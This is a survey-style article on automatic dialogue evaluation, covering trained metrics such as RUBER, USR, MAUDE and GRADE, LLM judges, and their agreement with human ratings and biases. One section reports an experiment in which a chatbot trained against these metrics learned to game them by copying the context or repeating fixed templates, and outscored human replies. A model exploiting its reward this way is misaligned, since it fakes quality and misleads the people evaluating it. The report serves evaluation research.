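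That is better than ADEM did on new data, but the task was easier. Some of the conversations came from the default simulator, which the classifier had been trained to detect. People judged this simulator to be human only 46.5% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers, and much of the correlation could come from this difference. People judged a simulator improved with the classifier's help to be human 80.4% of the time, about as often as real customers, yet the classifier still gave it a lower average score than real customers (0.78 versus 0.95).

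A language model can also act as the discriminator without being trained for the task. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), one reads a user's past behaviour and rates which of two replies the real user wrote. But without fine-tuning, Gemini was only 57% accurate at Meshi and colleagues' task. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) checked its judge on a case with a known answer, much as Li and colleagues had done. GPT-5 reconstructed the last message of 998 real conversations, and the judge rated how much each message resembled a user's. The real messages scored 4.07 on average and the reconstructions 2.94, though these averages don't show how often the judge would be right about a single pair.

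Veyret and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of realism with another quality, because their volunteers voted on both the realism and the coherence of simulated customers. Across the four models in the vote, how hard a model was to detect in whole conversations had a Spearman correlation of 0.8 with its realism rating and 0.2 with its coherence rating. Four models are too few to establish either figure, and a random ordering of the models would give a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six.

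The results also depended on the classifier. When Veyret and colleagues used word counts instead of a neural network, Gemma became the hardest model to detect, and the correlation with realism fell to 0.4. The neural network easily detected even the Qwen simulator, which people found about as realistic as real customers. The researchers suggest that the network detects statistical differences that people can't perceive, which would make its accuracy a poor guide to how realistic a conversation seems to a reader.

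## Evaluators trained without human ratings: RUBER, USR and their successors

Unlike discriminators, which need a chatbot's replies for training, another group of evaluators needs only human conversations. Their developers pair each context with its real reply as a positive example and with a reply from another conversation as a negative one, so a program can produce millions of training examples without human ratings. On ordinary responses, the best of these evaluators have agreed with people at least as well as ADEM did on its own test set. But training on random replies mostly teaches an evaluator to recognise whether a reply is on topic. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues also found in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022) that a chatbot can easily learn to get high scores with bad replies.

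### Learning from real and random replies

Let s(c, r) be the evaluator's score for response r in context c, and let r⁻ be a random reply. A common training objective is the ranking loss

loss = max(0, Δ − s(c, r) + s(c, r⁻))

where the margin Δ is the lead that the real reply should have over the random one. Suppose the context is "Why not adopt one?", the real reply is "I hope so, but it's hard to find one", and the random reply is "The match starts at eight." With a margin of 0.05 and scores of 0.60 and 0.58, the loss is 0.05 − 0.60 + 0.58, or 0.03. Training changes the network to raise the first score and lower the second. Once they reach 0.62 and 0.56, the sum is −0.01, the loss is 0, and this pair has no further effect.

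The loss would also be 0 with scores of 0.99 and 0.01, so it teaches the network an order but not a scale. Huang and colleagues, who trained their metric GRADE this way, list this as a limitation because people give absolute grades. They think it may be why GRADE's agreement with people varies between training runs.

Other evaluators learn to estimate the probability that a reply is real. If half the training examples are real, the ideal estimate is

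P(real) = p(r | c) / [p(r | c) + p(r)]

where p(r | c) is how often people give reply r in this context and p(r) is how often they give it in general. If "I don't know" makes up 1% of replies both here and elsewhere, its score is 0.5. A reply that people give 2% of the time here but only 0.01% of the time in general scores 0.02/0.0201, or 0.995. Even a perfect evaluator of this kind would therefore measure how specific a reply is to its context. This helps against dull replies, but a rude answer would score as high as a helpful one if both were equally specific to the question.

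Real evaluators also fall predictably short of this ideal. A random reply is usually about something else, so an evaluator can identify most negatives just by checking whether the reply and the context share a subject. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham, 2021) lists errors that such an evaluator often misses. For example, an interviewer asks "What starting salary would you expect here?" and the reply is "If you work overtime, I will pay you extra salary." The reply is on topic, but the ideal evaluator would give it a low score because it is something the interviewer would say, not the applicant. Random sampling almost never produces such a pair for a network to learn from.

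Some random replies happen to suit the context, and training then penalises good replies. This may be fairly common when contexts are short, since the crowdworkers in Bruni and Fernández's study identified random replies only about two thirds of the time.

### RUBER

RUBER (Referenced metric and Unreferenced metric Blended Evaluation Routine) combines an evaluator trained without human ratings with a comparison to a reference response. *RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method around the same time as ADEM, and the 2018 conference version added a test on a second dataset.

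RUBER's referenced half is a variant of vector extrema. It takes both the largest and the smallest value in each position of the word vectors, joins them into one vector twice as long, and computes the cosine between the response's vector and the reference's. This makes the score more stable. In the earlier two-word example, a small change in one word lowered the vector extrema score from 0.99 to 0.15, but it lowers RUBER's version only from 0.71 to 0.70.

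The unreferenced half is a neural network that scores how well the response fits the previous message. A recurrent network turns the message into a vector q and the response into a vector r. A small network then takes q, r and the product qᵀMr, which resembles ADEM's context term, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Tao and colleagues trained this half with the ranking loss and a margin of 0.05 on 1.4 million pairs of messages and replies from Douban, a Chinese forum.

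RUBER rescales its two scores to run from 0 to 1 and was tested with four rules for combining them. A good reply that differs from the reference might score 0.2 for similarity to the reference and 0.8 for relatedness to the message. The minimum of these is 0.2, the geometric mean 0.4, the arithmetic mean 0.5 and the maximum 0.8.

Nine volunteers then rated replies from a retrieval system and a neural generator as 0 (bad), 1 (borderline) or 2 (good). The sample size was 300, apparently for each system, since the p-values fit that number. These are the Spearman correlations with the human scores:

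| Metric | Retrieval system | Neural generator |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| ROUGE | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Similarity to the reference | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Relatedness to the message | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| RUBER, maximum | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| RUBER, minimum | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| RUBER, geometric mean | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| RUBER, arithmetic mean | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| One volunteer with another | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The relatedness score, which uses no reference, did better than the similarity score, and adding the reference improved it slightly. Taking the maximum did worst of the four rules for combining the two scores, because a response then needs a high score on only one of them to do well. RUBER's correlations are more impressive than ADEM's 0.43, because each covers a single system, while ADEM's figure pooled four sources of very different quality. But RUBER had the advantage of less noisy human ratings,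 since nine volunteers rated each response instead of one.

Tao and colleagues describe RUBER's correlation as near-human, but their comparison favours the metric. They compared RUBER with the average of the volunteers' scores, which is much less noisy than one person's, while the human figure compares single volunteers with each other. If any two volunteers correlate at 0.50, one volunteer should correlate with the average of the other eight at about

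8 × 0.50 / √(8 + 8 × 7 × 0.50) = 0.67

RUBER's best result is 0.49, so it was well below a typical volunteer.

The second test applied RUBER without retraining to 150 pairs from another Chinese forum, Baidu Tieba. The relatedness score's correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and that of RUBER with the geometric mean from 0.45 to 0.35 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.48), which was still higher than that of any word-overlap metric in the test. A later version, BERT-RUBER, which uses word vectors from BERT, did much worse on English conversations, where Huang and colleagues report average correlations of 0.18 and 0.20 on two collections and −0.08 on a third.

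### USR's component scores

Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, did without the reference response. They used two collections of conversations. In Topical-Chat, each response should draw on a given fact, and in PersonaChat, each speaker has a short invented biography. USR computes several scores for a response using RoBERTa, a language model that, like BERT, learned by predicting hidden words, and combines them into one.

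The masked-language-model score estimates how likely the response's wording is. A program hides one word of the response at a time and has RoBERTa estimate the probability of that word from the context and the rest of the response. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. If three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30, or −4.61. Mehri and Eskenazi intended this score to measure whether a response is understandable and natural. Every extra word makes the sum more negative, so the score depends on length as well as wording.

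The retrieval scores come from a copy of RoBERTa trained further on real and random responses to estimate the probability that a response is real. One version uses the conversation and the fact or biography, and the other uses only the fact or biography. Mehri and Eskenazi expected these scores to measure whether a response maintains the context and uses the fact. They also expected the scores to measure how interesting a response is, because a generic response is as likely to be a random example as a real one and should score about 0.5.

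USR combines its scores using a regression fitted to human ratings. Six dialogue researchers rated responses to 60 contexts from each collection, with three raters per response. They judged whether each response was understandable, natural and interesting, maintained the context, and used the fact, and they also gave it an overall grade. The regression predicted the overall grade from the other five ratings, and its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the actual grades. USR replaces each of the five human ratings with an automatic score.

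USR still relies partly on human ratings. The component scores need none, but the regression's weights come from ratings, and the researchers chose the component that best matched the human ratings for each quality. USR uses ratings much less than ADEM does, but the combined score's results are somewhat optimistic if the same ratings were used for both fitting and testing.

### How well USR agreed with people

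These are the response-level Spearman correlations with overall quality, on 300 responses from Topical-Chat and 240 from PersonaChat:

| Metric | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| METEOR | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Masked-language-model score | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Retrieval score, fact or biography only | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Retrieval score, with conversation | 0.32 | 0.48 |
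| USR, combined | 0.42 | 0.47 |

On Topical-Chat, combining the scores clearly helped. METEOR also did far better than it had on Twitter, probably because a good Topical-Chat response has to use a particular fact, which the reference is likely to mention too.

On PersonaChat, the retrieval score, one of USR's components, correlated better with human ratings than the combined score did. The difference is only 0.01 in this table, but the paper also reports a second coefficient, on which the retrieval score leads by 0.61 to 0.41. The main text labels the first set of figures Spearman and the second Pearson, while the appendix reverses the labels. The abstract gives 0.48 as USR's result on PersonaChat, but that figure is for the retrieval score alone.

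Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the retrieval score's success to PersonaChat, where a good response depends heavily on the conversation and the biography. Four of the regression's five inputs came from that retrieval score. The fifth, the masked-language-model score, barely correlated with overall quality on PersonaChat and probably made the combination worse.

At system level, USR ranked the systems in the same order as human raters on both collections, a Spearman correlation of 1.0. There were only five systems on Topical-Chat and four on PersonaChat, and one in each group was a person writing new replies. The other four on Topical-Chat were a single model with four ways of choosing words. A random ordering would match the human ranking one time in 120 with five systems and one time in 24 with four.

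The order is also uncertain. People gave two of the Topical-Chat settings average ratings of 2.40 and 2.39, based on 60 responses each. A different set of 60 contexts could easily reverse them, which would lower USR's correlation to 0.9, the same as BLEU-2, METEOR, ROUGE-L and BERTScore had on Topical-Chat.

On PersonaChat, F-1, a word-overlap score that combines precision and recall over single words, also reached 1.0. But Mehri and Eskenazi show that F-1 is a poor guide, since on Topical-Chat a string of the ten most common words and punctuation marks scored higher than their trained chatbot. They recommend using USR alongside human evaluation to choose between versions of a model during development, but not to claim that one method is better than another.

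### What MAUDE and GRADE add

Sinha and colleagues designed MAUDE to score live conversations, where no reference exists. It computes a vector for each utterance with a small version of BERT, and a recurrent network then reads these vectors in order. For training, they added damaged copies of the real reply to the usual mismatched replies. They made these copies by shuffling, dropping or repeating words. They also trained versions of MAUDE with only one kind of negative example, which shows how much the choice matters. These are the average scores on PersonaChat:

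| Negative examples in training | Real reply | Real reply, words shuffled | Random reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched replies only | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Damaged replies only | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.62 |

The version trained only on damaged replies could hardly distinguish a random reply from the real one. RUBER's older kind of network, when trained only on mismatched replies, scored shuffled replies slightly above the originals (0.47 to 0.44). Training on both kinds fixed the worst failures. But it also narrowed the gap between MAUDE's scores for real and random replies from 0.40 to 0.29, so adding one kind of negative example can weaken what an evaluator learns from another.

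Sinha and colleagues compared MAUDE's scores, averaged over each conversation, with existing human ratings of 28 chatbot configurations. Its mean Spearman correlation across eight qualities was 0.24, compared with 0.23 for a simpler evaluator built on the same language model and 0.20 for RUBER's unreferenced half. MAUDE's correlation was 0.73 for inquisitiveness but 0.23 for how much people enjoyed the chat, 0.21 for making sense and −0.04 for avoiding repetition.

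GRADE adds a graph of topics. It extracts keywords from the context and the response and looks them up in ConceptNet, a network of everyday concepts. It then links each context keyword to each response keyword, with a weight of 1 divided by the number of steps between them in ConceptNet, so keywords two steps apart get 0.5. A neural network combines this graph with BERT's encoding of the two texts.

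Huang and colleagues also replaced random negatives with replies that resemble the real one. They took some from the middle of a list of keyword search results, and others from the five most similar replies in a random thousand. On everyday conversations from DailyDialog, this choice mattered more than the map:

| Version of GRADE | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Full version | 0.281 |
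| Without the topic map | 0.254 |
| With random negatives | 0.215 |

The harder negatives raised the Spearman correlation from 0.25 to 0.37 on responses from a generative model, but only from 0.15 to 0.16 on responses from a retrieval model.

GRADE worked on other conversations without retraining. Its average correlation was 0.30 on EmpatheticDialogues, where people discuss emotional experiences, and 0.58 on ConvAI2, a collection based on PersonaChat. It still missed some errors in on-topic replies. In one example, it gave a high score to a reply that would have suited the previous utterance better than the one it was supposed to answer.

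Later evaluators extend these methods. According to *FineD-Eval* (2022), MDD-Eval uses artificially expanded training data to work across different kinds of conversation, and DEAM scores the coherence of a whole dialogue instead of a single response.

### Responses optimised for a high score

A good correlation on ordinary responses doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a chatbot to score well. To test this, Deriu and colleagues trained Blenderbot, an existing chatbot, using each metric's score as a reward, so that high-scoring replies became more likely. Training on a robust metric should have improved the replies. They ran each experiment ten times and kept the run with the highest score.

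In nearly every case, the chatbot settled into one of three habits. It gave the same reply whatever the context, copied parts of the context, or filled a fixed template with words from the context. This table compares each metric's Spearman correlation with people on 800 ordinary PersonaChat responses with the average scores it gave to human replies and to the replies the chatbot had learned to give:

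| Metric | Correlation on ordinary responses | Score of human replies | Score of optimised replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval score | 0.61 | 0.927 | 0.977 |
| USR, masked-language-model score | 0.30 | 0.267 | 0.852 |
| USR, combined | 0.59 | 7.51 | 7.54 |
| MAUDE | 0.36 | 0.951 | 0.933 |
| Adversarial Turing Test | −0.10 | 0.002 | 0.813 |
| Blenderbot's own language-model score | 0.27 | 0.153 | 0.250 |

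Deriu and colleagues tested six metrics on three collections of conversations, and the optimised replies outscored human ones in 15 of the 18 cases. The count is slightly uncertain because, on two of the collections, people and one retrieval chatbot have identical average scores on five of the six metrics, which may be a copying error. No one rated the optimised replies. Deriu and colleagues call them obviously flawed, which is fair for a system that says the same thing to everyone, although some of the fixed replies would be acceptable once.

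USR's combined score isn't robust, though it looks fairly robust here because the reward training didn't find the best way to exploit it. Copying the context scored 8.93, well above human replies, and copying also beat human replies on the other two collections. The weakness probably comes from training on random replies as negative examples. Almost none of these are too close to the context's topic, and a copy of the context is as close as a reply can be.

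On two of the three collections, the fixed reply that scored well on MAUDE contained questions. This is consistent with results elsewhere, where MAUDE correlated most strongly with human ratings of inquisitiveness.

The Adversarial Turing Test resisted copying. But although Gao and colleagues had trained it against repeated attacks, it still scored the optimised replies hundreds of times higher than human ones. For ordinary responses, its correlations with human ratings were 0.15 on DailyDialog, 0.39 on EmpatheticDialogues and −0.10 on PersonaChat. Greater accuracy at detecting machine replies had therefore not made it a reliable measure of quality.

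### Harder negative examples

The most direct way to stop an evaluator from checking only the topic is to train it on bad replies that are on topic. SSREM, a successor to RUBER described in *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), replaces the single random reply with four harder ones, chosen partly by speaker.

For each context in the DailyDialog++ dataset, crowdworkers wrote five misleading replies, which resemble the context in content but are not suitable answers. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* used them to test DEB, an evaluator pretrained on 727 million Reddit conversations and then trained further on the dataset. DEB distinguished suitable replies from random ones with 88% accuracy, but it did substantially worse on the misleading ones despite the large amount of conversation data it had learned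 from.

Writing misleading replies by hand is expensive, so Gupta and colleagues had a language model produce them in two ways. The first method deletes parts of a suitable reply and fills the gaps to fit a different conversation. For a question about a hotel stay, it produced a reply in which the speaker enjoyed the marriage. The second method writes a reply to a different conversation but includes keywords from the original context. For "How long did it take you to get your license?", it produced "We will bring our license and documents."

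They tested the results by having a model pick the real reply from six candidates, where guessing would be right 17% of the time. These are the results when the five wrong candidates were the crowdworkers' misleading replies:

| Negative examples in training | Real reply ranked first |
|---|---|
| Random replies | 68.4% |
| Filled gaps | 75.8% |
| Keywords and related words | 78.8% |

The improvement is useful, but even the best version chose a misleading reply about one time in five. The gap-filling method also lowered the model's accuracy from 84.9% to 82.1% when the wrong candidates were random replies.

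Training a metric on harder negative examples may not protect it from a chatbot trained to exploit it. Deriu and colleagues tested two metrics that were trained on more than random replies: MAUDE also used damaged replies, and the Adversarial Turing Test also used replies from repeated attackers. On at least two of the three collections, each metric scored replies optimised against it above human replies. Deriu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no remedy.

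## Large language models as judges of dialogue

A large language model can score a response from a prompt that describes the task, without training on rated examples. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) notes that chatbot evaluation increasingly relies on such LLM judges. The judges' measured agreement with people ranges from very high on narrow yes/no questions about a reply to almost none on the empathy or naturalness of counselling sessions. Like the trained metrics that preceded them, LLM judges can give high scores to bad replies when a chatbot learns to exploit them.

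### What goes into the prompt

A typical prompt contains the conversation, the qualities to consider and a scale. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* prints the prompt that the organisers of a 2025 contest used with Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial evaluator, look only at the chatbot's turns, and grade ten qualities from 1 to 5. It defines each quality in one line and tells the model to return only the scores.

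Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) tested many prompts in their contest entry, *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*. They gave the judge only the name of a quality, its definition, one or three rated examples, or an instruction to check its own answer. They also showed it the full conversation, a part of it or a summary. For eight of the ten qualities, the combination they chose used a definition and no examples. The portion of the conversation shown to the judge made slightly more difference than the choice among three small models. But each comparison used at most about 90 conversations, which gives a correlation a standard error of about 0.1, so some of the differences between prompts are probably due to chance.

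A judge can compare several responses instead of grading each one separately. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, asked their judges to grade and rank three replies to the same context. Ranking can separate replies that would all get the same grade, but it doesn't show whether the best one is any good. Comparing responses in pairs requires many judgments. Ten systems need 45 for every context, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

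A third option is a checklist, or rubric, written for a single conversation. In *Audio MultiChallenge*, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) had people break down the ideal reply into separate requirements, such as "Avoids mentioning leather products". The judge answers yes or no to each, and a reply passes only if it meets them all.

### Averaging over possible ratings

Two methods from 2023, LLM-Eval and G-Eval, established much of this procedure. LLM-Eval uses a single prompt to get scores for several qualities at once, as the contest organisers later did. G-Eval has the model first write out evaluation steps from a description of the quality, and then takes account of how probable the model finds each rating:

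score = Σ s × P(s)

where s runs over the possible ratings and P(s) is the model's probability of answering s. Suppose a judge has these probabilities for two responses:

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most probable rating | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Response B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.7 |

The most probable rating is 4 for both, but A has a higher weighted score. Weighted scores are useful when most ratings are the same, because a metric with many ties can't rank responses well.

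If a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, one can ask the model the same question repeatedly, with random sampling switched on, and average the ratings. A single rating of response A has a standard deviation of 0.7, and averaging 20 ratings reduces it to 0.7/√20, or about 0.16. Neither averaging nor using the probabilities corrects a bias, such as a preference for long replies.

### How an LLM judge differs from ADEM

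ADEM learned from 2,872 ratings of the overall quality of Twitter replies, so scoring another trait would have required new ratings and retraining. With an LLM judge, a developer can change which trait is scored by editing a sentence in the prompt. The LLM judge also works from the words of the conversation, whereas ADEM worked from three vectors of 50 numbers each.

Human ratings still influence LLM judges indirectly. Companies use them to train many language models to produce answers that people prefer, and Elizabeth and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why the models' judgments agree with people's. But those ratings mostly concern an assistant's answers, so they may be a poor guide to judging small talk or counselling. A developer who uses an LLM judge doesn't need ratings to train an evaluator, but still needs some to check it.

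### Where agreement is high

The highest agreement comes from the checklists of Gosai and colleagues. They tested spoken dialogue systems on 452 conversations, using 1,712 checklist items, and had people and six LLM judges label replies item by item. The judges worked from the text of each reply. These are the kappas with the human labels:

| Judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.87 |
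| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.77 |

The best judge agreed with people on about 93% of items. Its verdicts on whole replies are less certain because a conversation has 3.8 items on average. If errors were independent, the judge would get every item right in about 76% of conversations (0.93^3.8). Many of the errors in the other conversations would not change the verdict, since a reply that fails two items still fails if the judge catches only one of them.

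*MultiTalk* (2026) reports similarly high agreement on much broader qualities. It tests speech models that play a named participant in a recorded meeting. Its judges score things like clarity, relevance and awareness of the group. On 100 samples, 20 from each of five models, Gemma-4-31B's scores had Spearman correlations with human scores of 0.85 for general quality, 0.85 for handling several speakers, and 0.89 for how well the model played its role. Qwen3.5-27B's correlations were 0.76, 0.77 and 0.73.

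The samples were probably easy to tell apart. The five models averaged between 3 and 19 for general quality, while the real participants averaged 81, so many of the models' replies must have been useless. The correlations also pool five systems of unequal quality.

*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) compares a language model judge's ratings with human ratings on 360 conversations about programming tasks, 30 from each of 12 systems. The weighted kappa between them was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. For every pair of systems whose human naturalness ratings differed significantly, the judge ranked the two systems in the same order as the human raters.

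### Where agreement is low

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StoryMI*, found almost no agreement on some of the same qualities. They had six language models generate counselling sessions in the style of motivational interviewing, which helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology rated 120 sessions, 20 from each model, and two LLM judges used the same instructions. These are the Pearson correlations with the experts' ratings:

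| Quality | GPT-5-Nano | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Naturalness | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Adherence to the counselling method | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Depth | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Progress | 0.43 | 0.54 |

With 120 sessions, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0 runs from −0.18 to 0.18, so the judges' agreement on empathy was weak at best.

Disagreement between the experts can't fully explain these results. Their weighted kappa was 0.79 for adherence, compared with 0.51 overall, yet neither judge's correlation for adherence was above 0.17. For empathy, a lack of variation is probably part of the reason, because a handful of sessions determines the correlation when nearly every score is the same. The experts' average empathy scores for two of the six models were 4.97 and 4.95 out of 5. GLM-5 gave GPT-5-Nano's sessions an average of 4.98, so at most 2% of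 them got less than a 5.

The LLM judges also overrated naturalness. The experts gave GPT-5-Nano's sessions an average of 3.20, while GPT-5-Nano itself gave them 4.39 and GLM-5 gave them 4.81. Meng and colleagues recommend using LLM judges to screen large numbers of sessions for depth and progress, and experts to check empathy and naturalness. By contrast, *The ICASSP 2026 HumDial Challenge* (2026), a contest for spoken dialogue systems, uses a language model to judge the empathy of the text and 20 people to judge the emotional appropriateness and naturalness of the audio.

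A larger model did somewhat better on everyday conversation, but still not well. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 50 human-annotated samples from DailyDialog. Even after extensive work on the prompt, the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings was 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style. It exceeded 0.5 for two qualities judged against the real reply, which were how close the response was in meaning and how much of the real reply's information it contained.

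### The 2025 contest

*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* describes a contest in the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge. For the test set, undergraduates held 120 conversations with six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and then answered a survey about each one. The organisers limited entrants to open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters to encourage efficient methods.

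Nobody beat the organisers' own simple prompt. These are the Spearman correlations with the students' ratings for that prompt and for the best entry from each of the two teams:

| Quality | Organisers' prompt | Elizabeth and colleagues | Other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Trust | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Skill | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Talent | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
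| Capability | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Non-repetition | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Proactivity | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Curiosity | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The official scores are inflated because the organisers averaged the correlations without their signs. They did this in case an entrant had reversed a scale, but it also gives an evaluator credit for ranking conversations backwards. The organisers' prompt scored 0.17, Elizabeth and colleagues 0.15 and the other team 0.14. With the signs included, the averages fall to 0.12, 0.06 and 0.09, which puts the other team ahead of Elizabeth and colleagues.

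Small models are only one possible reason for the low correlations. Only one person rated each conversation, which makes the ratings noisy. The students and the judge also answered different questions. Students rated whether their conversational partner "had genuine empathy", while the judge rated whether the chatbot demonstrated understanding and compassion. A student who believes no machine has genuine empathy could give a very compassionate chatbot a low score. The prompt's definitions of skill and talent were nearly identical, so the judge had little basis for scoring them differently.

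*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* also reports that all the evaluators favoured Mistral over the other chatbots, although the students ranked it much lower. Averaging several judges' scores would not have corrected this shared error, and agreement among the judges would have made the wrong ranking look more reliable.

### Do concrete questions explain the difference?

Model judges seem to do well when a question has a definite answer in the text, such as whether a reply mentions leather products. People can reasonably differ about whether a reply sounds natural. Consistent with this, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people more about whether a reply contained certain information than about its style. In the contest, the organisers' prompt did best on non-repetition, which a reader can check by looking for repeated content.

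LLM judges can be unreliable even when they answer yes/no questions. Mendonça and colleagues built a test set of 600 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, 100 in each of six languages. Annotators trained in linguistics marked each conversation for defined problems, such as self-contradictions or false statements. LLM judges did not reliably detect a lack of empathy, common sense or relevance. Models that reason before answering did consistently better than models that don't, but still much worse than people.

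The result is harder to interpret because the researchers used GPT-4.1's labels to find conversations with a balanced range of problems. The set therefore includes GPT-4.1's false alarms and probably under-represents the problems it tends to miss.

The main difference is that each question in *Audio MultiChallenge* is specific to one conversation. To decide whether a reply "lacks empathy", a judge must work out what an empathetic reply would have been, whereas a checklist writer has already decided what a good reply must contain. A checklist is therefore somewhat like a reference response, but it allows for many wordings.

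But concrete questions can't be the whole explanation. *MultiTalk* reports correlations above 0.8 on broad qualities. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* reports a kappa of 0.70 on naturalness, while GPT-5-Nano's correlation on naturalness in *StoryMI* was 0.01. Both judges agreed with the experts much more on depth and progress than on coherence, though depth and progress are no more concrete. In the contest, overall quality was the broadest question but had one of the highest correlations. Agreement also depends on the conversations, raters and judges, which differ between these studies.

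None of these studies compared checklists with broad ratings directly, by having the same people and the same judge score the same conversations both ways. Even if checklists produced closer agreement, they might measure less of what matters. The items in *Audio MultiChallenge* cover memory, instructions, consistency and corrections, which suit an assistant. It is much harder to list in advance what a good reply to "what do you want to do tonight?" must contain.

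### Are judges indistinguishable from people?

Zhang and Traum conclude that LLM judges are statistically indistinguishable from human ones. They took 20 conversations from ConvAI2 and collected three replies to each: the original human one, one from a basic model, and one from LAPDOG, a system that adds retrieved stories to the speaker's invented biography. Two people, one of them an author of the paper, graded all 60 replies, as did ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

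The two people's grades had an average Pearson correlation of 0.44. The average between a person and a model ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Zhang and Traum used the Williams test to check whether two correlations that share a rater differ, such as whether the first person agrees more with the second person than with DeepSeek-R1. They found no significant differences.

The test could have missed large differences because it included so few conversations. The researchers calculated each correlation separately for the three sources of replies, with 20 replies per source. With 20 replies, a correlation of 0.44 has a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.74. To show that a model can replace a person, researchers would have to set the largest acceptable difference and collect enough ratings to rule out anything larger. The two people also agreed little with each other, so their agreement is an easy standard for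 the models to match.

Average ratings from people and LLM judges agree well. Both rated the original human replies highest (3.85 from people and 4.08 from LLMs), followed by the basic model's (2.83 and 2.60) and LAPDOG's (2.45 and 2.40). But the difference between the basic model and LAPDOG was not significant, so the clear result is that both groups rated the human replies above the others.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) applies a stricter standard to 54 LLM judges, using 1,994 items, each annotated by three people. It first requires a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human scores, which 36 judges achieved. It then compares each judge's kappa with the average kappa between the human annotators (0.80), and 27 judges passed. The second step catches judges that consistently score too high or too low, which correlation does not detect.

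### Current judges and older benchmarks

Testing a current LLM judge on the responses and ratings used for ADEM or USR would show directly how much automatic evaluation has improved. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023), from the early days of LLM judges, is the closest study to this. It evaluated models including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2 Bison on 12 existing datasets, six with ratings of single replies and six with ratings of whole dialogues.

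Mendonça and colleagues consider most such datasets outdated because they contain obsolete chatbots' replies to conversations between people. Those chatbots often made obvious mistakes, so a judge could do well on these datasets and still miss the subtler faults of a modern system. Two of the recent studies reuse old conversations, from DailyDialog and ConvAI2, but with new replies or new ratings. Their correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 are therefore not directly comparable with those of earlier metrics, although they don't suggest a dramatic improvement on everyday chat.

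### Preference for length

Gosai and colleagues found a strong, roughly linear relationship between the average length of a system's replies and the share of checklist items it satisfied. A long reply can satisfy more items by including more information. To counter this, the checklists also contain items that a reply fails if it mentions something the user had ruled out.

Better systems may also write longer replies, so the relationship doesn't prove that the judge is biased. The researchers read replies from the Gemini models, which scored highest, and found no evidence that length was the main reason for their scores. A better test would add irrelevant sentences to the same reply and see whether its score rises. Sai and colleagues similarly altered replies to test ADEM, which instead gave shorter replies higher scores.

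### Preference for the first response

When a judge compares two responses, their order can affect its choice. Suppose it recognises the better response in 60% of pairs and picks whichever comes first in the rest. If a developer always puts the new system first, and the two systems are equally good, the new system will win 30% + 40%, or 70%, of the comparisons.

The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time, and count a win only if the same response wins both times. In this example, each system would win 30% of the pairs and the other 40% would be ties. The share of verdicts that change with the order also measures the bias. Shuffling the responses, as Zhang and Traum did, takes fewer queries and prevents the bias from favouring one system, but individual verdicts remain noisy.

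### Preference for a judge's own outputs

A judge may overrate text from the same model, perhaps because it finds the style familiar. Meng and colleagues checked for this by having both GPT-5-Nano and GLM-5, a model from another developer, score the counselling sessions:

| Sessions written by | GPT-5-Nano's score | GLM-5's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 4.45 | 4.69 | −0.24 |
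| Phi-4 | 4.31 | 4.78 | −0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.94 | 4.17 | −0.23 |
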